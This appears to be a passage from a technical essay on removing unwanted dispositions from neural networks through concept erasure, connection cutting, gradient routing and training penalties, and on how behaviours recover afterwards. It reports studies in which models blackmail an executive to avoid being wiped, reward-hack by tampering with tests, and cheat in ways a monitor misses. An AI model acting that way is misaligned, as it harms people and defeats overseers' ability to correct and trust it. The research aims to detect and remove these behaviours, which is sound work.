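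The proof assumes that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Networks with suppression can violate this assumption. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines six components by XOR, an operation that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. One component carries $x_2$, two carry $x_1$, two carry the XOR of both inputs, and the last is always 0. Each matching pair cancels, so the network outputs $x_2$, and the component that carries $x_2$ would give the right answer alone. Removing one copy of $x_1$ makes the output wrong, and removing the other copy as well corrects it. An edit can therefore stop a behaviour merely because it leaves an interfering component in place, and a further edit can restore the behaviour. Similar interference may explain why, on the name task, ablating every head in GPT-2 small did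 less damage than ablating only the known circuit.

Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter test of faithfulness. Roughly, the circuit has to match the model over a continuous range of inputs and for every value that the ablated components could take. In small image classifiers, only 38 to 58 percent of circuits found with zero ablation kept their accuracy over such a range of replacement values. Finding a circuit that provably did so took between 3 and 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the ordinary search. The researchers looked only for blocking sets of up to three components. Nothing comparable is yet possible for a large language model.

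Someone editing a model can use any blocking set that spares enough of the model's other abilities, though, even if it isn't the smallest. Several methods try to cover many pathways without identifying each one.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

Many pathways may rely on the same piece of information. If every pathway for a self-preservation drive started from a signal that the conversation was about replacing the model, erasing that signal would block them all.

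*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection, which removes the signal for a concept from a model's activations one direction at a time. The researcher trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, projects out the direction the classifier used, and trains a new classifier on what is left. The researcher repeats these steps until new classifiers do little better than guessing.

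One round of removal is often not enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) explains that the usual classifier's direction depends mainly on the examples nearest the boundary between the two groups. Removing that direction prevents perfect separation but can leave most examples easy to tell apart. The paper instead proposes computing the average activation of each group and projecting out the difference between the averages.

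Suppose a network stores a signal, +1 or −1, in two coordinates, so that its activations are (1, 1) or (−1, −1). A classifier could rely on the first coordinate alone, and removing that direction would leave the second copy intact. The difference between the average activations for +1 and −1 points along both coordinates, and projecting it out turns both activations into (0, 0). One edit therefore removes all redundant copies stored in this way at one point in a network.

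*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives the exact condition for this kind of erasure. Let $X$ be the activations and $Z$ the label, such as whether the concept is present. No linear predictor can make use of $X$ if and only if every group has the same average activation:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z=i] = \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{for every } i$$

This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the label. For any loss that is convex in the prediction, no predictor of the form $b + AX$ then achieves a lower expected loss than the best predictor that ignores $X$.

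Equal averages are enough when the loss is convex. Replacing a predictor's outputs within a group by their average then can't increase the expected loss. A linear predictor's average output for a group is its output at that group's average activation. If all the groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average output, so always predicting that output does at least as well as the linear predictor.

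Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE uses the one that changes the activations least:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that covary with the label, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that this removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no concept. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that projecting out a steering direction is the same operation when the activations have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. The single-direction ablations that researchers have tried on dispositions are thus closely related to LEACE and share its limits.

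The main limit is that the guarantee covers only linear predictors, while a network also contains nonlinear ones. Suppose that after erasure one coordinate is always 0 when the concept is absent, and when it is present the coordinate is +1 nine times in ten and −9 the rest of the time. Both averages are 0, so the condition holds. But a neuron that activates only above 0.5 would detect 90 percent of cases with the concept, with no false alarms. The neuron's average output differs between the two groups, so after one layer the concept is linearly readable again. Even without the neuron, ranking cases by the coordinate puts a case with the concept above a case without it 90 percent of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes this point about ranking in general terms.

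Later layers can rebuild what an edit at one layer removed. To address this, the LEACE researchers propose concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure to each layer in turn, so that if a layer rebuilds the signal in linear form, it is removed again. They argue that this may be enough in practice because networks seem to encode many features linearly. An edit at every layer can still miss some pathways, however. For example, Jalal-Kamali projected out a single direction for clarifying questions at every layer, and the model still asked some.

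A drive is also hard to label. To fit LEACE, a researcher needs examples with and without the concept. If a drive is active in every example, the label never varies, so its covariance with the activations is zero and LEACE removes nothing. If the researcher instead labels the situations that trigger the drive, LEACE erases information about those situations. That could resemble the cheese vector in the maze network, which hid the cheese without removing the tendency to seek it. It could also impair the model on harmless tasks that depend on the same information.

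### Cutting connections

A component often contributes to both wanted and unwanted behaviour, so ablating it affects both. Cutting one of its connections is more selective. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) describes the aim as a cut across the circuit. A circuit search looks for connections from input to output that suffice for a behaviour, while a cut has to break every such route.

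They tried to stop GPT-2 small from writing toxic text. They treated its heads, its MLPs, the input and the output as 158 nodes joined by 11,611 connections. Each connection received an adjustable weight between 0 (cut) and 1 (intact), and they trained these weights to minimise

$$L(\text{ordinary text}) - \alpha\, L(\text{toxic text}) + \lambda R$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error and $R$ is a penalty for cutting many connections. The toxic text came from posts on the imageboard 4chan. After training, they rounded each weight to 0 or 1.

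The search cut 12 connections when it replaced the missing signals with zeros and 84 when it used averages. Another model scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. The "worst prompts" below are those for which the original model's continuations scored above 0.9. Lower errors mean better predictions.

| Model | Toxicity, all toxic prompts | Toxicity, worst prompts | Error on toxic text | Error on ordinary text | Error on ordinary text after a toxic passage |
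|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.95 | 4.26 | 4.62 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 5.03 | 4.28 | 4.62 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.90 | 4.18 | 4.52 |
| Fine-tuned on the same goal | 0.009 | 0.008 | 11.82 | 4.24 | 7.40 |

Cutting about one connection in a thousand lowered toxicity by 28 percent overall and by 40 percent on the worst prompts, with almost no harm to ordinary text. But Li and colleagues define removal as making the model bad at predicting toxic text, and neither set of cuts did that. With 84 connections cut, the model predicted toxic text slightly better than before.

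Some routes evidently survived, perhaps partly because the search favoured cutting as little as possible. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated toxic continuations but made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text after a toxic passage. The smaller edit left more of the toxic behaviour but did less damage.

### Training a capability into a removable region

All these edits are made after training has determined where the behaviour is located in the network. Gradient routing controls that location during training. A network learns by computing gradients, which indicate how to change each weight to reduce its error. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block some of these changes according to the data, so that selected examples update only a chosen part of the network. In a procedure they call "expand, route, ablate", they add extra neurons, direct the unwanted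 learning into them, then remove them.

For this to work, the chosen region also has to capture unlabelled examples, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the region has learned something useful for a topic, it also helps with other examples on that topic. This reduces the remaining error on those examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the same thing. In one test, they directed only the token for "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream. That coordinate also became closely aligned with the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

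Cloud and colleagues also tested gradient routing on something closer to a drive. An agent on a 5-by-5 grid could finish by reaching either a diamond or a ghost, and the researchers wanted it to reach the diamond. The reward was usually the same for both, and the agent could observe when it differed. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to avoid ghosts when the reward differed and to go to nearby ghosts when it was the same.

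Routing sent the updates from episodes with a known outcome to a diamond module or a ghost module, while the other episodes updated the network normally. Using only the diamond module, the agent went mainly for diamonds. When outcomes were known 5 percent of the time, it did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much information. The network had learned the two goals in separable parts, although the world was tiny and the researchers had specified both goals in advance.

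Later versions improved the separation and tested it in larger models. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. They left 20 percent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text. This leakage shrank as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

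Shilov and colleagues then trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia with biology as the target. At any given level of general knowledge, their model knew less biology than models trained with the biology articles filtered out, presumably because filtering leaves in the biology that other articles contain. The method slowed general learning by about 5 or 6 percent. Biology also took much longer to relearn than after a conventional edit to a finished model.

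Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language a separate module each. In models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing the modules had nearly the same effect as never training on those subjects. With only half the data labelled, an 800-million-parameter model performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60 percent of the way through its training, while a model trained without the labelled data performed like one 85 percent of the way through. The 60 percent probably includes general language skill that no module should contain. Roland and colleagues caution that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted capability overlaps heavily with a wanted one.

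### Routing applied to reward hacking

These experiments mostly removed knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, which is closer to a disposition. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned both a solution and the code that tested it, so it could earn full reward by tampering with the test. A monitor detected when the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed two other kinds of cheating.

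The researchers added two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to each MLP, one to keep and one to remove. When the monitor flagged an answer, training on it updated only the removable adapter. Training on other answers updated both. The researchers also trained the model on separate programming problems with the removable adapter switched off, so that the model would work without it.

| Training method | What happened |
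|---|---|
| No intervention | The model cheated on most attempts |
| Penalty for detected cheating | It stopped using the detected method and cheated in an undetected way on about 26 percent of attempts |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | It cheated on about 22 percent of attempts |
| Two adapters with routing, the removable one deleted | It hardly cheated at all |

In the comparison run without routing, both adapters learned from every answer, so deleting one left plenty of cheating. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38 percent of attempts before the deletion and almost never afterwards. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it also solved about 16 percentage points more than the starting model. Adding an adapter and deleting it later was not enough, because training also had to keep the cheating out of the rest of the network.

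It is less clear that the removable adapter captured the undetected kinds of cheating. Ward and colleagues suggest that these never developed in the 8-billion-parameter model, because it could already earn the reward by the detected method and had little to gain from finding another. They also looked for absorption in small models and found only weak evidence, whereas Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly updated the parts reserved for Spanish. In six toy tasks, however, undetected cheating sometimes occurred throughout training, and routing still reduced it more than the other methods did.

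In a larger test, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on recorded programming work. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and only a fifth of those were labeled. When a prompt told the finished model to look for exploits on 99 new tasks, it attempted none, while the version without routing attempted them on about 80 percent. Without that prompt, both versions cheated on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks, so an ordinary test would hardly have distinguished them. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method in this test. They note that a model that ignores an instruction to find exploits may not be desirable in practice.

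Gradient routing can isolate a learned drive only if someone anticipates the drive and recognises at least some examples of it before training. If a drive emerges unexpectedly, its pathways form without routing. The region set aside for the drive can also absorb useful skills, so ablating it removes them too. If undetected examples have too little in common with detected ones, the rest of the network may still learn the drive from them.

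### When a narrow edit is enough

Editing one component is enough if every pathway goes through it. Training sometimes produces this arrangement without anyone designing it, and the single direction that carries much of emergent misalignment is fairly close to an example.

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that it happens in a toy model with three attention heads and three features. Each head's contribution to a feature is

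$$c = o\,v \tanh(qk)$$

where $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$ are weights that start at small random values. For almost every random start, if the starting weights are small enough, training puts nearly all of each feature in one head. What that head fails to supply shrinks with the fourth power of the starting scale, so halving the starting weights reduces it by a factor of about 16. This is probably because the contribution multiplies several weights together, so a head with a small early lead grows faster and finishes the job before the others have grown.

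In this model, a single ablation would remove a feature almost completely. But the feature is equally likely to end up in any head, so a researcher would have to find the right head again after every training run. By contrast, some of Ye's sorting networks developed extensive redundancy under ordinary training. The theorem shows that training can concentrate a function without being designed to, but not that it usually does so in large models.

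A narrow edit can also work when the remaining pathways are too weak to produce the behaviour. Suppose three pathways add 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to the logit of an action, and the model takes the action only if the total exceeds 0.5. Ablating the strongest pathway leaves 0.3, so the behaviour stops. It will return if later components respond by adding more than 0.2, or if another situation raises the total by more than that. An editor can therefore ignore weak pathways if the safety margin is large enough, but has to measure that margin in the edited network and in varied situations.

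Whether a partial reduction is enough depends on the harm. If each toxic sentence does a little damage, 28 percent less toxicity is worth having. Roland and colleagues' modules even make the degree of reduction adjustable, because a capability returns gradually as its module's output is turned up from zero to full strength. But an agent with a drive toward self-preservation might need to evade shutdown only once. If an edit reduces the chance of evasion from 10 percent to 1 percent per opportunity, the chance of at least one evasion in 100 independent opportunities falls only from nearly 100 percent to 63 percent. Bringing that chance below 1 percent would require a rate of about one in ten thousand per opportunity, which a test with a few hundred prompts could not confirm.

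## Recovery during generation and further training

An ablation can block every pathway for a behaviour in a single pass through a network and still fail to remove the behaviour. A language model generates each token in a new pass that takes the earlier text as input, so a later pass can restore behaviour that was missing from an earlier one. Further training can also rebuild the behaviour by changing the weights. Tests that measure only the next token would miss both kinds of recovery.

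### Removing an idea from written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. To test whether one sentence in it matters, a researcher can delete the sentence, let the model continue from that point and see whether the final answer changes. But the model often writes the same idea again a few sentences later, and then the deletion has removed very little. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling until the idea stays away:

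1. They cut the chain of thought just before the target sentence and have the model write a new continuation.
2. They search the continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the match is close, they cut just before the matching sentence and resample from there.
4. They stop when no close match appears.

The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. To measure its importance, they use only continuations in which the idea never returns:

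$$\text{importance} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{idea absent}) \;\|\; p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{sentence present})\,\big]$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero if they are identical.

Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario that Anthropic researchers had designed. A model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that the same executive is having an affair. They took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence.

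Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" were the easiest to remove, and usually disappeared within one to four rounds. Removing them hardly changed what the model did, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For two equally likely outcomes, a divergence of 0.002 would mean a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. Under a simpler measure that ignored restatement, all kinds of sentences had seemed about equally important, so accounting for recovery changed the estimates of importance, much as it did for attention heads.

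Macar and colleagues suggest that the survival statements are mostly rationalisations, but they call this a null finding and don't treat it as settling whether models act from self-preservation. That caution seems right, because resampling removes a sentence but leaves the weights and the emails announcing the wipe unchanged. A drive could shape the plan without the model ever stating it. In one of the paper's examples of a planning sentence, the model proposes to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the wipe, a plan that already has survival as its aim.

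The models also tended to override inserted sentences. When Macar and colleagues added handwritten expressions of doubt or ethical concern, the models ignored them in the next lines in about a quarter of the blackmail cases, and blackmail rates barely changed. The models ignored sentences with similar meanings that they had generated themselves at the same point only 11 percent of the time, and some of those sentences eliminated blackmail entirely. A researcher who edits a chain of thought by hand could therefore underestimate how much its content matters.

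### Correcting course under steering

Models can sometimes recover from a disturbance while it is still going on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain various topics while adding an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature to the residual stream at every token. They set each feature's strength so that a judge model gave first attempts about 30 out of 100 on average. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while adding a feature for body positions, it started writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and began again. The score rose from 0 to 75, although the second attempt included a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

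Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of steered responses and improved in about half of those, for an overall rate of 3.8 percent. The four smaller models stayed below 1 percent. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. These figures include only restarts that the model put into words, so they exclude any silent return to the topic. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the 70B model's rate of successful recovery to 14.8 percent.

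Off-topic text in a response can be enough to make a model restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening of a steered response, as if the copy had written it, and the copy sometimes restarted. The steering mostly hindered correction. The unsteered copy restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the steered model, and about 95 percent of its corrections succeeded, compared with about 50 percent of the steered model's.

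It is less clear why the model stays on topic afterwards, while the steering continues. The researchers compared three kinds of steered text in 447 episodes, using a simpler relevance score. Continuations with no on-topic text before them scored 8.7, continuations of an on-topic passage the same length as the correction scored 30.4, and the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. On-topic context therefore explains about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from an internal mechanism. Selection could also contribute, if the researchers chose these episodes because the correction had worked.

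They then tried to ablate the resistance by setting to zero 26 features that responded differently to matching and mismatched pairs of questions and answers. Restarts fell by a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 percent of responses, while ablating random features with similar activity produced no reduction. The three quarters of restarts that remained are only weak evidence of backups, because the 26 features may not form one mechanism, let alone all of it. About half were more active on off-topic text and about half on on-topic text.

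The result matters for editing because an edit that acts on every token leaves the prompt and the earlier text in place, and a capable model may use them to return to what it was doing. However, these models were returning to the user's question. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model might resist steering away from a harmful tendency in the same way, since it cannot distinguish helpful steering from an attack, but they leave the question open.

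### Retraining after an ablation

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) gave an early demonstration of recovery through training in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned small language models to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the model on the same task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of names a model finds with the share of its labels that are right. A perfect score is 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

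| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, place-name neurons removed | DistilGPT2, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After removal | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of the skill but regained nearly all of it within two epochs of retraining. The skill also moved between layers. Before the removal, the last layer held 22 percent of the neurons most strongly associated with place names, more than any other layer. After retraining it held 9 percent, and layer 4 held the most. The neurons that took over the skill had often already responded to related words. One neuron in layer 5, which had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze", also came to respond to "Damascus" and "Maltese". Lo and colleagues suggest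 that such neurons were primed for relearning, though they caution that the relationship is loose.

The DistilGPT2 results fit this account poorly. Removing random neurons did far more damage than removing the place-name neurons, so the ranking evidently did not identify the neurons this model needed most. The model's score also ended well above where it started, which suggests that the extra training was improving it anyway. Recovery in two epochs is not obviously fast either, since the original fine-tuning lasted only three.

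Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2 ten times in a row. In each cycle, Kapelko used sparse autoencoders on two MLP layers to find features that responded more to false statements than to true ones, and ablated up to 50 of them. Kapelko then fine-tuned the model for five epochs on only false statements, which the paper calls adversarial training. The deception score dropped after every ablation and recovered during the training, often to a higher level than before. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 41.5 to 56.5.

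Kapelko's experiment doesn't really establish the paper's conclusion that the representation of deception is redundant and distributed. The model has only 82 million parameters, and "deception" here means producing a false statement when a prompt calls for one. The score measures how strongly internal features respond to false statements rather than counting lies directly. Most importantly, the model had 1,000 false statements to learn from in every cycle, and its features would probably have adapted to them even without an earlier ablation.

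The rising perplexity has a similar problem, because most of the increase happened during the fine-tuning, which could have harmed general language ability by itself. Kapelko did not ablate random features for comparison, and acknowledges that doing so would have strengthened the evidence.

A list of components made before further training may not identify the same functions afterwards. Kapelko first tried to ablate the same numbered features throughout, but fine-tuning had changed the model's activations so much that the original autoencoder no longer described them. Perplexity reached 120 after the first round.

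### Blocking a disposition during training

In both of those studies, the training came after the ablation. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, ablates directions for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning, so that the model has to learn a solution that doesn't use them. The aim is to change what the model learns from the same data. Nadaf similarly removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning, which prevented emergent misalignment.

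Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of an ablation, and then kept training to see whether it would hold. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give incorrect financial advice, which also made 40 percent of its answers to unrelated test prompts misaligned. To find the features responsible, they looked for ones that changed during this fine-tuning and tested each by steering. They kept 20 that could both induce misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. Then they started again from the original model and minimised

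$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{k} \max\big(0,\; s_k\,(z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}})\big)^2$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its activation in the original model, and $s_k$ is +1 or −1 depending on which direction goes with misalignment. The penalty applies only when training pushes a feature in that direction, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

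After one epoch with a very strong penalty, misalignment fell from 40 to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers became incoherent. A more moderate penalty gave a better balance, reducing misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six subjects while adding 2.7 percentage points of incoherence. The models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on. The same 20 features worked for all six subjects, even though the researchers had found them using only financial advice.

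With more epochs, the misalignment gradually came back despite the penalty on layer 20. To test whether later layers had learned to compensate for the penalty, Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze all of them, but the misalignment still returned. Replacing the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the original model's as it generated each token eliminated the misalignment, so the signal was already present by layer 20. A new search of that layer found other features that could steer misalignment, and penalising both these and the original set during a new run kept misalignment consistently lower.

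This is unusually direct evidence that a broad disposition can develop through a different set of features when training blocks the first. The recovery also didn't require a surviving copy of the disposition, since the original model gave no misaligned answers on the test and the penalty was there from the start. The persona subspace that Nadaf found before fine-tuning suggests that the model may well have had some of the ingredients. But training kept rewarding bad advice, and broad misalignment is apparently one way for the model to get better at giving it.

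### Whether a hidden copy survived

Training can teach a behaviour to a network that never had it, so a behaviour's return after retraining does not show that the ablation missed a hidden copy. Lo and colleagues retrained on place names and Kapelko on false statements, so both models received examples of what the ablation was meant to remove. Their recovery shows that the damaged networks could still learn, but not whether anything had survived the ablation.

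A better test compares how quickly the edited network relearns with how quickly a similar network learns the behaviour for the first time. If $T_{\text{edited}}$ and $T_{\text{new}}$ are the numbers of training steps they need to reach the same level, the saving is

$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{edited}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose the edited network needs 50 training steps to recover the behaviour. If the other network needs 500, the edited one learned it in 90 percent fewer steps, and much of what the behaviour requires probably survived the edit. If the other network also needs 50, there is no sign of a hidden copy, even if 50 steps seems fast. Ideally the researcher would make the same ablation in both networks, because the damage might slow the edited network's learning and hide the benefit of anything that survived.

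Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, already uses comparisons of this kind. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) uses a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data as its standard. It also describes a test in which researchers fine-tune on harmless data that doesn't contain the removed content. Unlearned models tend to recover the content anyway, whereas a model that never saw it ideally would not. Recovery under those conditions is much better evidence that something survived, because the new data couldn't have taught the content directly.

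*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 2 models were trained on the removed data. Models that had unlearned the data by several standard methods regained it quickly, while a model retrained without it was the most resistant. The standard methods had therefore left behind something that helped the models relearn the data. The paper's own method produced resistance between these two results.

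One edited model may gain more accuracy than another during relearning simply because it began lower. To account for this, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) saves models throughout unlearning and selects those with nearly the same accuracy on the removed knowledge. After relearning, it compares their accuracy on questions held back from the relearning data.

Relearning speed is more convincing evidence when it agrees with a direct measurement of the network's internal representations. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured both in an eight-layer transformer trained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. It recovered French immediately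 if the researchers reintroduced the language before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less readily afterwards.

They explain the delay using small transformers trained on an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions. Fine-tuning on text that used only half of the expansions quickly stopped the models from producing the others. But the models could still interpret the missing expansions in their context for orders of magnitude more training steps.

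Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to whether the weights move in a consistent direction or at random. With their optimiser, each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, so $t$ updates move it about $\eta t$ in a consistent direction but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ in random directions. The number of steps needed to move a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for consistent movement and $1/\eta^2$ for random movement. When they varied the learning rate, the time taken to lose the behaviour scaled as $1/\eta$ and the time taken to lose the representations scaled as $1/\eta^2$. A learning rate ten times smaller would thus delay the loss of the behaviour by a factor of 10 and the loss of the representations by a factor of 100.

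This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning first suppresses a behaviour and only much later, by random drift, destroys what supports it. Someone who tests the model soon after the behaviour stops would be testing a model that still has nearly everything needed to restore it. Training for much longer might eventually destroy that too, but because the drift doesn't target the unwanted behaviour, it would presumably also erode other abilities that the new data doesn't exercise.

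For a learned drive, the right comparison network is hard to find. If fine-tuning added the drive, researchers can use the model from before fine-tuning. If the drive emerged during pretraining, they would have to train a new model without it, and they may not know which data to leave out. The comparison network also needs the skills that the drive uses. An edited model that can still plan and argue might relearn to resist shutdown sooner than a less capable model would, even if the edit had removed the drive completely. Gradient routing has an advantage here because researchers can compare the result with a model trained on filtered data. In the gradient routing experiment on biology knowledge, the removed knowledge was slow to return.

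### Early and late ablation in mice

Biologists have run a related experiment on hunger, a drive in the ordinary sense. AgRP neurons, a group in the hypothalamus named after a protein they produce, promote feeding. In *NPY/AgRP Neurons Are Essential for Feeding in Adult Mice*, Luquet, Perez and colleagues (2005) engineered mice so that diphtheria toxin would kill these neurons, which let the researchers choose when to ablate them.

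Within a week of one injection, the adult mice were eating less than a fifth of their normal amount, and they lost about 20 percent of their body weight. They drank more water than before, so they still had the physical skill to reach the feeding tubes and lick. Other laboratories ablated the same neurons around that time. Their methods and results differed somewhat, but the review *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* reports agreement that sudden loss of these neurons in adulthood causes life-threatening anorexia.

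Mice that lost their AgRP neurons just after birth grew up almost normally. About 85 percent of the cells were gone, but the mice weighed only about 11 percent less than the others and ate as much at nine weeks. To check whether the few remaining neurons, or new ones of the same kind, were responsible, Luquet and colleagues gave some of these mice the toxin again as adults. In two experiments, 5 of 7 and 5 of 8 survived, so most no longer depended on AgRP neurons. The mice that died may have depended on neurons that survived the first dose.

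The resemblance to BLOCK-EM is informative because in both cases an early block left time for another route to form while there was still pressure to produce the behaviour. The comparison has limits, since a developing brain isn't a network under gradient descent, and newborn mice may not need these neurons to feed. Researchers could also borrow the second dose of toxin as a test, by ablating the original components again after retraining brings a behaviour back. If the behaviour stops, retraining had restored the old pathway. If it continues, it no longer depends on those components, and relearning speed can help show how much of the alternative pathway existed before retraining.
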